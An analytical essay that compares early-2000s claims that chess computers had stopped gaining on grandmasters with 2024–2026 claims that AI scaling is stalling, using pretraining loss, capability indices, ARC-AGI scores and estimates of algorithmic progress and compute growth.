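*¿Mejoran los ordenadores más rápido que los GMs?* (2003), the Spanish edition of the second part of ChessBase's series, stressed that humans were improving too. In the third part, Sonas gave computers' performance ratings, the ratings implied by their results against people. These rose by 203 points, from 2444 in 1995–1997 to 2647 in 1998–2000, but by only 62 more in 2001–2003. He thought even those 62 points came from beating weaker players more heavily. People rated above 2550 were scoring as well against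 computers as they had five years before.

This seemed to conflict with computers' progress against each other. Sonas estimated that faster hardware added 40 points a year on the SSDF list and better software another 30. If these gains had carried over to games with humans, computers would have been pulling away by 70 points a year.

He had good reasons to think that they didn't carry over in full. A 17-ply search covers everything that a 15-ply search covers and more, which gives the newer program a large advantage over the older one. A grandmaster doesn't calculate that far ahead, so the two extra plies matter less. Programmers could also buy old programs, play thousands of games against them and find weaknesses in their opening books, which would help little against people. SSDF's cut to its ratings in 2000 was consistent with his view. Stockfish's later gain between versions 3 and 13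 supports the general point, as it was 40% smaller against other engines than against its own predecessors.

Human players could improve their results against computers in ways that ratings from games between computers would not show. Sonas found that computers did better as a match went on, probably because the human got tired, so a grandmaster could do better by agreeing to shorter matches. In his conclusion, quoted in Coding Horror's *Chess*, he described a "dynamic balance" in which the top 20 players were drawing their matches against computers and the rest of the top 200 were scoring the same 35% to 40% as a few years earlier.

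### Why the balance was misleading

The main weakness was the small number of games. *Computers vs computers and humans* (Sonas, 2003), published two months before the October article, estimated the strength of individual programs from a handful of tournaments. Shredder scored 8½ out of 10 in each of two events in Argentina, but its performance rating was about 2740 in one and 2620 in the other because the second group of opponents was weaker. That difference of about 120 points is almost twice the 62-point gain that later suggested a slowdown.

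Donninger (2003), in *Does Kasparov play 2800 Elo against a computer?*, replied to Sonas within two days. Donninger, a statistician, had written Brutus, one of the programs concerned. He pointed out that Sonas had given no confidence intervals, and that the Elo formula underestimates weaker players' chances. A program therefore tends to get a higher performance rating against stronger opponents, even if it plays no better. If the average strength of the human opponents changed between Sonas's three periods, the computers' performance ratings would have changed too.

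The 62-point gain was uncertain. If each three-year period had 100 games, roughly the number SSDF used for its correction, and about a third were drawn, each performance rating would have a 95% margin of error of about 55 points. The difference between two ratings would have a margin of about 78. The true gain could therefore have been anywhere from −16 to 140 points, or −5 to 47 points a year, which is consistent with both a complete stall and nearly the usual pace of progress.

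The apparent slowdown is even less certain because both gains depend on the middle rating, for 1998–2000. If luck had raised that rating by 50 points, the true gains would have been 153 and then 112, instead of 203 and then 62. Sonas wrote that computers had done unusually well in those years. The total gain, which doesn't depend on that rating, was 265 points in about six years, or 44 a year. That is more than 60% of the 70 a year he expected from computers' games with each other, so by his figures most of that progress carried over to games with humans.

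The run of drawn matches was also weaker evidence than it seemed. Two equal players who draw half their games would tie a six-game match about 23% of the time, and seven in a row only about once in 34,000 attempts. Even with two-game matches, the chance of seven ties in a row would be about one in a thousand. Equal strength alone therefore does not explain the run, and either luck or the way people played these matches must have contributed. A reader commenting under the article in 2014 raised one possibility, that Junior's human operators, not the program, had accepted Kasparov's offer of a draw in 2003.

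We would also expect a series of close matches while computers were overtaking humans. Suppose computers gained 30 rating points a year on the best players and drew level halfway through Sonas's five years. They would have started 75 rating points behind and finished 75 ahead. Their expected score in a six-game match would have risen from 2.4 points to 3.6. Seven short matches might easily not have revealed a change that small, and the expected average score would have been exactly even.

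Finally, the score of a match depends on both players, so it can stay level for reasons that won't last. Playing shorter matches removes most of a grandmaster's fatigue, but that gain comes only once, and a trick against computers works only until programmers fix it. Hardware and software improved every year, so humans would have had to keep finding new improvements of about the same size to stay level. Sonas did say that everything depended on who improved faster, but five years of drawn matches gave little reason to expect humans to keep up.

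### What happened next

Sonas's view held up for about a year. In November 2003 Kasparov drew a four-game match with Fritz. But in October 2004, Hydra and Fritz each scored 3½ out of 4 against grandmasters in Bilbao. Hydra was a special-purpose machine that linked 64 computers, while Fritz ran on a laptop. In June 2005 Hydra beat Michael Adams, the world's seventh-ranked player, by 5½ to ½.

IEEE Spectrum's *Rise of the Machines* (2005) offered two explanations. Kasparov had retired, so the remaining humans were weaker, and programmers had learned to counter strategies people used against computers, such as blocking the position with pawns. Frederic Friedel of ChessBase, which publishes Fritz, said that about 18 months earlier the company had begun adding more chess knowledge so that Fritz would play quiet positions with a recognisable plan. ChessBase had accepted that Fritz might lose some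 points against other programs, but the loss was too small to measure. Sonas was right that playing well against humans was a partly separate skill, but programmers could work on it too, and ChessBase started within months of his articles.

The magazine left out Deep Junior, a third program at Bilbao in 2004, which Regan lists as scoring only 1½ out of 4. A fairer test combines all the programs' results at Bilbao in 2004 and 2005 with Hydra's match against Adams and Deep Fritz's 4–2 win over Kramnik, the world champion, in 2006. The computers scored 26 points out of 36, or 72%, which corresponds to a lead of 166 Elo points. With a generous margin of error, the range is about 58% to 87%, so the computers were clearly ahead. In the three matches of 2002 and 2003 against Kramnik and Kasparov, they had scored 9 out of 18.

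Jeff Atwood, a programmer, still expected a plateau in about 2006, after Hydra's win but apparently before Kramnik's defeat. In a Coding Horror post that quoted Sonas at length, he agreed that the top 200 players were holding their ground, and added that small increases in speed and better algorithms were unlikely to bring meaningful gains from then on. This claim was stronger than Sonas's and badly wrong, since the top SSDF rating rose by another 656 points between 2006 and 2020.

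In 2009 Pocket Fritz, running on a phone, scored 9½ out of 10 in the Mercosur tournament. Its opponents were much weaker than Kramnik or Adams, so the score alone doesn't show that a phone could beat the champion. To compare Pocket Fritz with the earlier machines, we need a measure that depends less on the strength of its opponents.

### Could anyone have seen the rise in the moves?

Regan rated players by the quality of their moves instead of their results. The engine Rybka 3 analysed nearly every legal move in each position. A statistical model trained on thousands of games by people rated 1600 to 2700 then converted a player's choices into a rating. Regan left out the first eight moves of each game, repeated positions, and positions where one side was more than three pawns ahead. A six-game match usually provides about 200 moves to judge but only six results.

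| Year | Machine and opponent | Machine's score | Machine's move rating | Opponent's move rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Chess 4.7, Levy | 1½/5 | 2120 ± 490 | 2280 ± 415 |
| 1989 | Deep Thought, Levy | 4/4 | 2885 ± 325 | 1820 ± 560 |
| 1996 | Deep Blue, Kasparov | 2/6 | 2915 ± 200 | 2610 ± 235 |
| 1997 | Deep Blue, Kasparov | 3½/6 | 2850 ± 190 | 2585 ± 260 |
| 2002 | Deep Fritz, Kramnik | 4/8 | 3055 ± 140 | 2885 ± 155 |
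| 2003 | Deep Junior, Kasparov | 3/6 | 2855 ± 275 | 2750 ± 305 |
| 2003 | Fritz, Kasparov | 2/4 | 2955 ± 175 | 2475 ± 395 |
| 2005 | Hydra, Adams | 5½/6 | 3160 ± 115 | 2825 ± 175 |
| 2006 | Deep Fritz, Kramnik | 4/6 | 2985 ± 160 | 2740 ± 265 |
| 2009 | Pocket Fritz, Mercosur field | 9½/10 | 2905 ± 165 | 2250 ± 265 |

The margins are two standard errors, roughly 95% ranges. Regan sees steady progress over the whole period, and the rise is too large to be chance. Machines went from 2120 in 1978 to an average of about 2880 in Deep Blue's two matches, roughly 40 points a year.

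Over the period that Sonas studied, however, the rise is hard to see. The average for the three matches of 2002 and 2003 is 2955, about 70 points above Deep Blue's, with a margin of error of about 180. Regan's method also loses resolution somewhere between 2900 and 3100, which hides some progress at the top. So judging the moves would not have proved Sonas wrong in 2003, and he couldn't have used this method then because it relies on Rybka 3, which did not exist until 2008.

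The machine's moves rated higher than the human's in all three drawn matches, but this does not show that computers were already the better players. The machine's moves also rated higher in 1996, by 305 points, when Kasparov won 4–2. Regan warns that the method measures similarity to Rybka 3, and rewards accuracy more than the difficulty of the problems a player sets. That probably favours machines over people, so the ratings are safer for comparing one machine with another.

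Such a comparison shows progress that the drawn matches hid. In 2009 Pocket Fritz, running on a phone, played moves that rated about the same as Deep Blue's. Regan notes that championship-quality play had reached ordinary hardware and software soon after Deep Blue retired. People could see this at the time. Atwood's new home PC examined 4.45 million positions a second, about a 45th of Deep Blue's 200 million. He quoted an article suggesting that a much slower desktop chess computer might already match Deep Blue, because newer programs spent less time on bad moves. Kasparov had been drawing with programs that anyone could buy, six years after losing to a machine with 480 special-purpose chess chips.

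## Claims from 2024 to 2026 that AI scaling is stalling

Since late 2024, many people have argued that large language models are approaching a plateau. Their arguments are usually about scaling, the practice of training larger models on more data with more compute. As in chess, people have meant different things by a plateau, and evidence against one version of the claim can support another.

Developers train these models in two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and the developers reward good results. Most claims of a stall concern pretraining.

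### What people claimed

In November 2024, several news outlets reported that the leading AI companies were getting weaker gains than expected from pretraining. In January 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) said that pretraining "may be hitting a wall" and that companies were turning to models that reason at length before answering. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) made a similar point that month, noting that nobody had yet released a model much larger than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of March 2023.

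These accounts did not make clear what had gone wrong. A company might have trained a much larger model that predicted text less well than expected. The model might have predicted text as well as expected but been little more useful than earlier models. Or the company might have failed to train the larger model properly, which would be no evidence about what a successful attempt could achieve.

The Stanford AI100 study, in which a panel of experts assesses the field every five years, published its third report on 10 November 2026. According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, the panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years. It now thinks that new, high-quality data are running short and that compute for the leading models costs too much. It expects smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason to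 drive the next phase. The panel is claiming that returns are diminishing and forecasting that developers will change methods, which is milder than the article's headline.

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, also argues that returns diminish, but mainly to dispute the idea that AI systems will soon improve themselves at a runaway pace. Naam estimates that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself, and sees no sign of acceleration. Naam still expects "incredibly rapid AI progress" by the standards of almost any other technology, so this is not a forecast of a plateau.

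Two other prominent critics make mostly financial claims. Zitron (2026), in *AI Is Slowing Down*, argues that the industry needs at least $3 trillion in revenue by the end of 2030 and that its plans depend on ever more borrowing. (Some of the arithmetic is off. Zitron puts 190 gigawatts of planned data centres at $9.5 trillion to $15 trillion, but the quoted price of $80 billion to $100 billion per gigawatt gives $15 trillion to $19 trillion.)

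Marcus (2026), in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, points to expensive training, price wars and falling share prices. The brief technical claims are that language models are unreliable and follow instructions poorly, and that AI-written code may have caused a large Microsoft outage. Marcus offers no evidence for the claim about the outage. Marcus accepts that the models may be improving but doubts that they will improve fast enough to justify the investment.

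Investors can lose money on a technology that keeps improving, but the financial claims still matter for a plateau because a company that cannot raise money cannot keep adding compute. Yearly progress could then slow even if each doubling of compute helped as much as before.

### Three years of OpenAI's pretraining

For two years, outsiders could not properly check the reports of November 2024, because companies kept their pretraining results secret. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's results back to GPT-3.5, released in 2022. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), he argued that modern AI techniques mostly draw on the intelligence that pretraining produces, so pretraining progress is the thing to track.

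The measure is pretraining loss, also known as log-perplexity. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, and the pretraining loss is the average over every token in a test text. If the model always gave the correct token a probability of 40%, its loss would be 0.92. At 47%, it would be 0.76.

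*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing major new results in mathematics. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), three researchers at METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, fitted two straight lines to the published losses, leaving out an unreleased model. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

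The slow stretch largely supports the reports of 2024, at least for OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 was little better at prediction than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. The main exception before 2026 was GPT-4.5, a larger model, which reached 0.876. Raschka reads the same graph as proof that pretraining is not plateauing. That is true of 2026, but someone who had seen only the results up to GPT-5.2 could reasonably have called them a plateau.

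### Similar loss, very different ability

OpenAI's models became far more capable during those years anyway. Anthropic's chief science officer replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), comparing pretraining loss with scores on AECI, the company's internal capability index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on the reply, lists these figures:

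| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by only 0.002 in loss but by 22 points in capability. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different data, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable (Faisal 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

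*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's improvement over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss measures the model before reinforcement learning begins, so it cannot reflect this improvement.

OpenAI applied reinforcement learning to its o-series models' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. In outline, the model makes many attempts at a problem whose answer a computer can check, such as a maths question with a known result or a program that must pass tests. The training process scores the attempts and adjusts the model to make the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. Over many problems, the model gets better at dividing a task into steps, checking intermediate results and abandoning approaches that fail.

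Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each step right 95% of the time. It will solve about 36% of such problems. If it learns to catch and repair four out of five of its mistakes, it will get each step right 99% of the time and solve about 82%, though its ability to predict the next token in somebody else's text may hardly have changed.

The table also allows a rough comparison of the gains from pretraining and reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5, which had better pretraining, scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o. The o1 model scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o with no improvement in loss, and o3 gained another 6.5. These comparisons are not controlled, since the models differed in other ways too, but they show a real gain from pretraining and a larger one from reinforcement learning.

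Developers were also still adding compute. OpenAI reported using about ten times as much compute as before on both reinforcement learning and the model's reasoning at the time of use, and found that performance improved with more compute, as it had in pretraining. Someone who tracked only the size of pretraining runs in 2024 would have missed this.

Ivanov made a wider estimate in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), using open-weight models, which anyone can download and test. He measured the pretraining loss of 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He estimated that, among models with equal loss, capability rose 6.9 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a public scale that combines many tests. The best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year, so about half of their progress, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%, did not depend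 on lower loss.

The estimate shares a weakness with Thompson's regression on chess programs: newer models also tend to have lower loss, so the effects of newness and lower loss are hard to separate. Ivanov also doubts that the figure applies directly to the leading closed models. Even so, at the lower end of the range, other sources would contribute substantially.

Loss and ability can diverge even without reinforcement learning. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a more confident model will have a lower loss only if its accuracy rises enough to match. Suppose one model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time and always gives its answer a probability of 60%. Its loss is 0.59. A second model is right 90% of the time but always gives its answer a probability of 99.9%. Each confident mistake adds so much to the loss that the second model's is 0.69,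 so someone choosing by loss would pick the less accurate model.

### Capability before and after the reports

Epoch AI's public index does contain a flat stretch, but it came before the stories of November 2024:

| Date | Model | ECI score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.5 |
| April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 127.6 |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 |
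| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 |

In the 13 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo, the best score rose by 1.4 points, well within the margins of error. Over the next 26 months it rose by 35 points, or about 16 a year. A forecaster who extrapolated from the first period would have predicted a plateau just before progress sped up.

Over longer periods, Epoch AI estimates that index scores rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards. The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI notes that growth in METR's measure of how long a task AI systems can complete also sped up, by 40% in October 2024. The two measures may share some biases, because people choose tests with current models in mind. An index point has no natural size, so a doubling in points a year does not mean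 that models became useful twice as fast.

The acceleration may have been a one-off change at each company. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that began in 2024, observed in late 2026 that the 2024 break came from OpenAI's models, while Anthropic's progress did not speed up until late 2025. Each company's pace roughly doubled once, then held fairly steady. On this reading, both may have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning, Anthropic later than OpenAI. That would be good evidence against a stall, but not evidence that progress will keep accelerating.

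### Was the fall in loss a catch-up?

The steep fall in OpenAI's loss from February 2026 may also partly reflect delayed gains from earlier research. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had similarly described a model codenamed Spud, from around the time the loss began to fall faster. Averaged over the whole period from March 2023 to November 2026, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 is about 0.04 a year, which is about twice the earlier fitted rate rather than seven times.

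This explanation fits the third possibility left open by the 2024 reports, that the problem was in carrying out larger training runs. The public evidence for it is circumstantial. If it is right, a graph of OpenAI's results showed a delay at one company, which people mistook for a limit on the method.

The measurements are also open to doubt, because OpenAI used a small test set taken from its own code, and newer models train on more code. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but unlikely. Ivanov found that results for open-weight models hardly depended on whether he measured loss on code, web pages or other text. This weakens the objection but doesn't settle it for OpenAI.

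The way models divide text into tokens could also affect the loss figures. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. If the new tokens were 3% longer on average, an equally good model would have a loss of about 0.94 instead of 0.91, because each token would contain more text to predict. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would then be an improvement of about 0.03. But this could not explain why o3 had almost the same loss as GPT-4o.

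Anthropic's loss curve is some independent evidence that pretraining is still progressing. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's post, an unreleased model from November 2026 had a much lower loss than its predecessors. The model also scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, then the company's strongest released model, on Anthropic's capability measure.

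However, capability indices have not accelerated along with OpenAI's loss. On the figures above, the best ECI score rose 6.3 points between February and June 2026, or about 18 a year, which is too close to the earlier 15 to count as a change. Nobody has established why the two measures disagree, but METR researchers have suggested that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning, which next-token loss does not measure. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR calls this a hypothesis and has reviewed it less thoroughly than its regular research.

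### What saturated tests hide

Results on the ARC-AGI tests contrast most sharply with the claims of a stall. The tests use unfamiliar puzzles that are fairly easy for people and were originally very hard for language models. François Chollet, a co-founder of the ARC Prize, gave the scores on the first version in a statement reprinted by Willison (2024). GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024, a month after the reports of weaker pretraining, o3 scored 75.7%.

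Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) that o3 scored only 3% on the second, harder version of the ARC-AGI benchmark. The ARC Prize Foundation introduced a third version in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Mowshowitz gives the November 2026 results in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
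| ARC-AGI-1 | 5%, GPT-4o, 2024 | 75.7%, o3, December 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3%, o3, May 2025 | 95.8%, GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | Under 1%, leading models, March 2026 | 70.3%, GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | Under 1%, leading models, March 2026 | 79%, Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 |

Test scores can understate progress when a test is too hard or too easy. The score on ARC-AGI-1 rose by only five points in the four years from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, although models improved greatly at other things, because the puzzles were too hard to reflect most of that improvement. Gains also look smaller near the top of the scale. Halving a model's errors adds 25 points if it starts at 50%, but only 2.1 if it starts at 95.8%. Draws similarly compress the rating differences between the best chess engines.

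Flat scores on ARC-AGI-2 after November 2026 would be very weak evidence of a plateau. Researchers could still measure cost, speed or consistency across repeated attempts, which a single percentage doesn't capture. Epoch AI finds that tests typically saturate within one to three years, so it combines many of them into an index. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also concluded, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that capabilities on AI research tasks are rising quickly and becoming harder to measure.

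High scores also need caution. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public examples for ARC-AGI-1. More generally, Epoch AI warns that developers can optimise for particular tests, which makes some models look more capable than they are. A model's setup also affects its score. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, almost 30 points more than with the standard setup. These problems could not plausibly make a stall look like a rise from 3% to 95.8% in 18 months, but puzzle scores are a poor guide to how reliably a model does someone's job.

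### CSET's projection and the cost of better scores

An older forecast illustrates how returns can diminish without holding back results. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) looked at how often AI-generated programs passed their tests. Raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million had increased the pass rate from about 65% to 75%. CSET projected about 80% for a billion-dollar model and 90% for a trillion-dollar one.

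The pattern is easier to see in the failures:

| Computing budget | Pass rate | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 65% | 35% |
| $100 million | 75% | 25% |
| $1 billion | 80% | 20% |
| $1 trillion | 90% | 10% |

From $100 million upwards, each tenfold increase in the budget removes about a fifth of the remaining failures, so halving the failure rate from 20% to 10% takes about a thousand times as much money. This is a power law, which means that multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by another fixed factor. Here the second factor is about 0.8, which is close enough to one that progress from compute alone soon becomes extremely expensive.

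CSET noted, however, that record pass rates had already exceeded these projections when it published them, because users had found more inventive ways to use existing models. For example, a user can ask for several programs, run them all and keep one that works. If a model succeeds 65% of the time and its attempts are independent, at least one of three attempts will succeed 96% of the time. Real attempts often fail on the same hard problems, so the gain is smaller, but it can still exceed the gain from a much larger training budget.

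Like Berliner's forecast for chess in 1990, the projection treated one part of the system as fixed while people were improving that part. CSET acknowledged this problem, which makes its report more useful than the projection alone.

Naam's claim that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources fits this pattern, and it fits o3's results on ARC-AGI-1. Using 172 times as much compute, or more than seven doublings, raised o3's score from 75.7% to 87.5%, which roughly halved the failure rate. Replacing GPT-4o with o3 had raised the score far more.

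CSET also saw early signs that training compute for the largest models was growing more slowly. But the size of a training run had become a poor guide to progress by 2026. According to 机器之心, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had each taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, far fewer than people had often assumed.

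### Which claims hold up

| Claim | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pretraining gains had weakened by late 2024 | Largely supported | Loss hardly fell between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 |
| Pretraining had reached a lasting limit | Refuted | Loss fell sharply in 2026 |
| AI capability as a whole was levelling off | Refuted | The best ECI score rose 35 points from April 2024 to June 2026 |
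| Equal gains require ever larger increases in compute | Supported | CSET's failure rates and o3's results |
| Progress is not accelerating | Undecided | OpenAI's loss fell faster in 2026, but the capability indices kept their trend |
| AI feedback is too weak for runaway self-improvement | Undecided | These measurements do not isolate AI's contribution to research |
| Language models are too unreliable to justify the investment | Undecided | Capability scores do not measure reliability at work or profit |
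| A shortage of money will slow progress | Undecided | It depends on future funding |
| A shortage of good data will slow progress | Undecided | Nobody outside the companies knows how well artificial data can replace new text |

The most important unresolved claim about pretraining is that data is running short. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested how much data had mattered so far. They trained small models on every combination of published training methods and public text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025, then compared the results on ten fairly easy tests. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, while better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

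The two gains were mostly independent, so together they multiply to a factor of about 44 in six years. At that rate, the compute needed for a given score halves about every 13 months. Without the improvement in data, the compute needed would have halved only about every three years. A real shortage of good data could therefore slow pretraining considerably without stopping it.

Patel and Han found no particular reason to expect this, and they did not test whether text written by AI can make up for a shortage. Their experiments may also exaggerate the value of careful data selection, because small models can absorb less poor material than larger ones. OpenAI's falling loss in 2026 makes it unlikely that a data shortage had already stopped its progress, but it doesn't show how much useful text the company has left.

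## How far the comparison with chess carries over to language models

Chess engines kept improving after hardware improvements slowed, because programmers kept finding better methods. Language models could do the same if methods have contributed as much to their progress, and if developers can train and score models on the skills people want as easily as they can in chess. Chess programmers may also have been lucky to keep finding better methods. Another difference is that AI companies get more compute by buying ever more chips, while chess programmers mostly waited for cheaper ones.

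### How much came from better methods

Most later work starts from an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted an equation that predicts a model's loss from its size, training data and date. They attribute the saving to better methods when newer models reach the same loss with less compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports their estimate that the necessary compute halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

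Over the whole period, better methods cut the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of about 22,000, while the compute developers used grew roughly ten-millionfold. On a logarithmic scale, methods accounted for 38% of the combined gain. The roughly comparable shares for chess software are 31% for Crafty from 1995 to 2010 and 72% for Stockfish after that, so language models up to 2023 looked more like chess before its hardware gains slowed.

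The estimate shares a weakness with the regression on chess programs, because newer models also tend to use more compute. It also treats all developers as equally skilled at any given date. Anson Ho, the lead author, accepts in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that correcting this could make the growth rate as much as nine times slower.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the factor of 22,000 by experiment. They trained small models, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements saved less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements saved a factor of 7.9, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, on which today's language models are built. Multiplying the separate savings would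 have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Even with allowances for changes they had not tested, the total was under 100.

They then trained both designs at several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolated to the compute of leading models in 2023, the savings were:

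| Change | Factor saved |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352 |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7 |
| All other changes | 2.6 |
| Combined | About 3,360 |

The first two savings grow with compute, and they make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. For a small model trained with 10^16 operations, all the changes together might save only a factor of 20 in compute, less than the factor of 32 that ten years of Moore's law would bring. The same pattern appears in chess, where the result of Christiano's two proposed matches depends on which machine the engines use.

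Ho and colleagues looked for savings that grow with scale and judged them negligible. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues are more direct evidence, but Epoch AI points out that they are extrapolated over about five orders of magnitude of compute, which is a very long way. Suppose a new design's advantage grows in proportion to compute^0.25. Over five orders of magnitude, it grows 18-fold. If the exponent is 25% smaller or larger, it grows 9-fold or 37-fold instead. Gundlach and colleagues tested errors of that size in their own figures, and the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain.

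Such gains also make it hard to say how fast methods are improving. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if developers train one modern design with more compute every year, its advantage over an LSTM grows by 63% a year, even though nobody has invented anything new. Its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at a factor of two. Similarly, an unchanged Stockfish would show a growing advantage over the Fritz of 1995 on ever faster machines.

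### Estimates from 1.6 to 60

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) gives compute a larger role. It compares 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, and estimates separate effects for compute, release date and developer. Compute explained 80% to 90% of the best models' performance. Between late 2022 and early 2025, improvements shared across the field cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5, while the top model's compute grew almost 5,000-fold.

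That 5,000-fold growth figure is probably too high for the real frontier, because the top model in the first period was Llama 2 70B, even though OpenAI also released GPT-4 then. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts growth in the largest models' training compute at about fivefold a year, or 25-fold in two years. With shared methods contributing a factor of 7.5, compute accounts for 81% of the gain on a logarithmic scale if it grew 5,000-fold, and 62% if it grew 25-fold.

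Other estimates of yearly progress vary widely. At the low end, *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a follow-up by Gundlach, bases its estimate on a public contest to train a small model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. Like a chess rating list that uses a standard processor, the contest holds a lot constant, including the training data and approximate model size. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a higher estimate, made in 2025 from benchmark scores. The highest comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which tracks the least compute any model has needed to reach a given capability.

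| Estimate | What it compares | Yearly saving in compute |
|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | Small models, fixed data | 1.6 times |
| Patel and Han | Small models, with better data | 1.9 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Equal loss, extrapolated to large models | 2.1 times |
| Ho and colleagues | Equal loss, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7 times |
| *From AGI to ASI* | Equal benchmark scores | 6 times |
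| Epoch AI | Best guess, all training included | 10 times (2 to 50) |
| MIRI | Least compute for a given capability | 16 to 60 times |

The figures rise as the comparisons allow more kinds of improvement. One of these is distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger one's output. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. Stockfish's networks benefit from Leela's training in the same way, so in both fields some of the improvement credited to software comes from compute used to train another system.

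For a forecaster, how much progress would survive a slowdown in compute matters more than the choice between 3 and 10. The main estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. If it saves a larger proportion at large scales, part of the measured progress will disappear when developers stop scaling up. In that case, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), even a sudden leap in methods might bring limited benefits until developers had enough compute to use the new methods.

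### Cheaper chips and bigger budgets

After Deep Blue, chess engines got more compute while the cost of their machines fell, whereas AI developers get most of their additional compute by spending more. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the largest cloud companies' capital spending grows by about 70% a year, and chips deliver about 30% more computing per dollar each year. The compute these companies can buy therefore multiplies by 2.2 each year. On a logarithmic scale, bigger budgets account for two-thirds of that growth.

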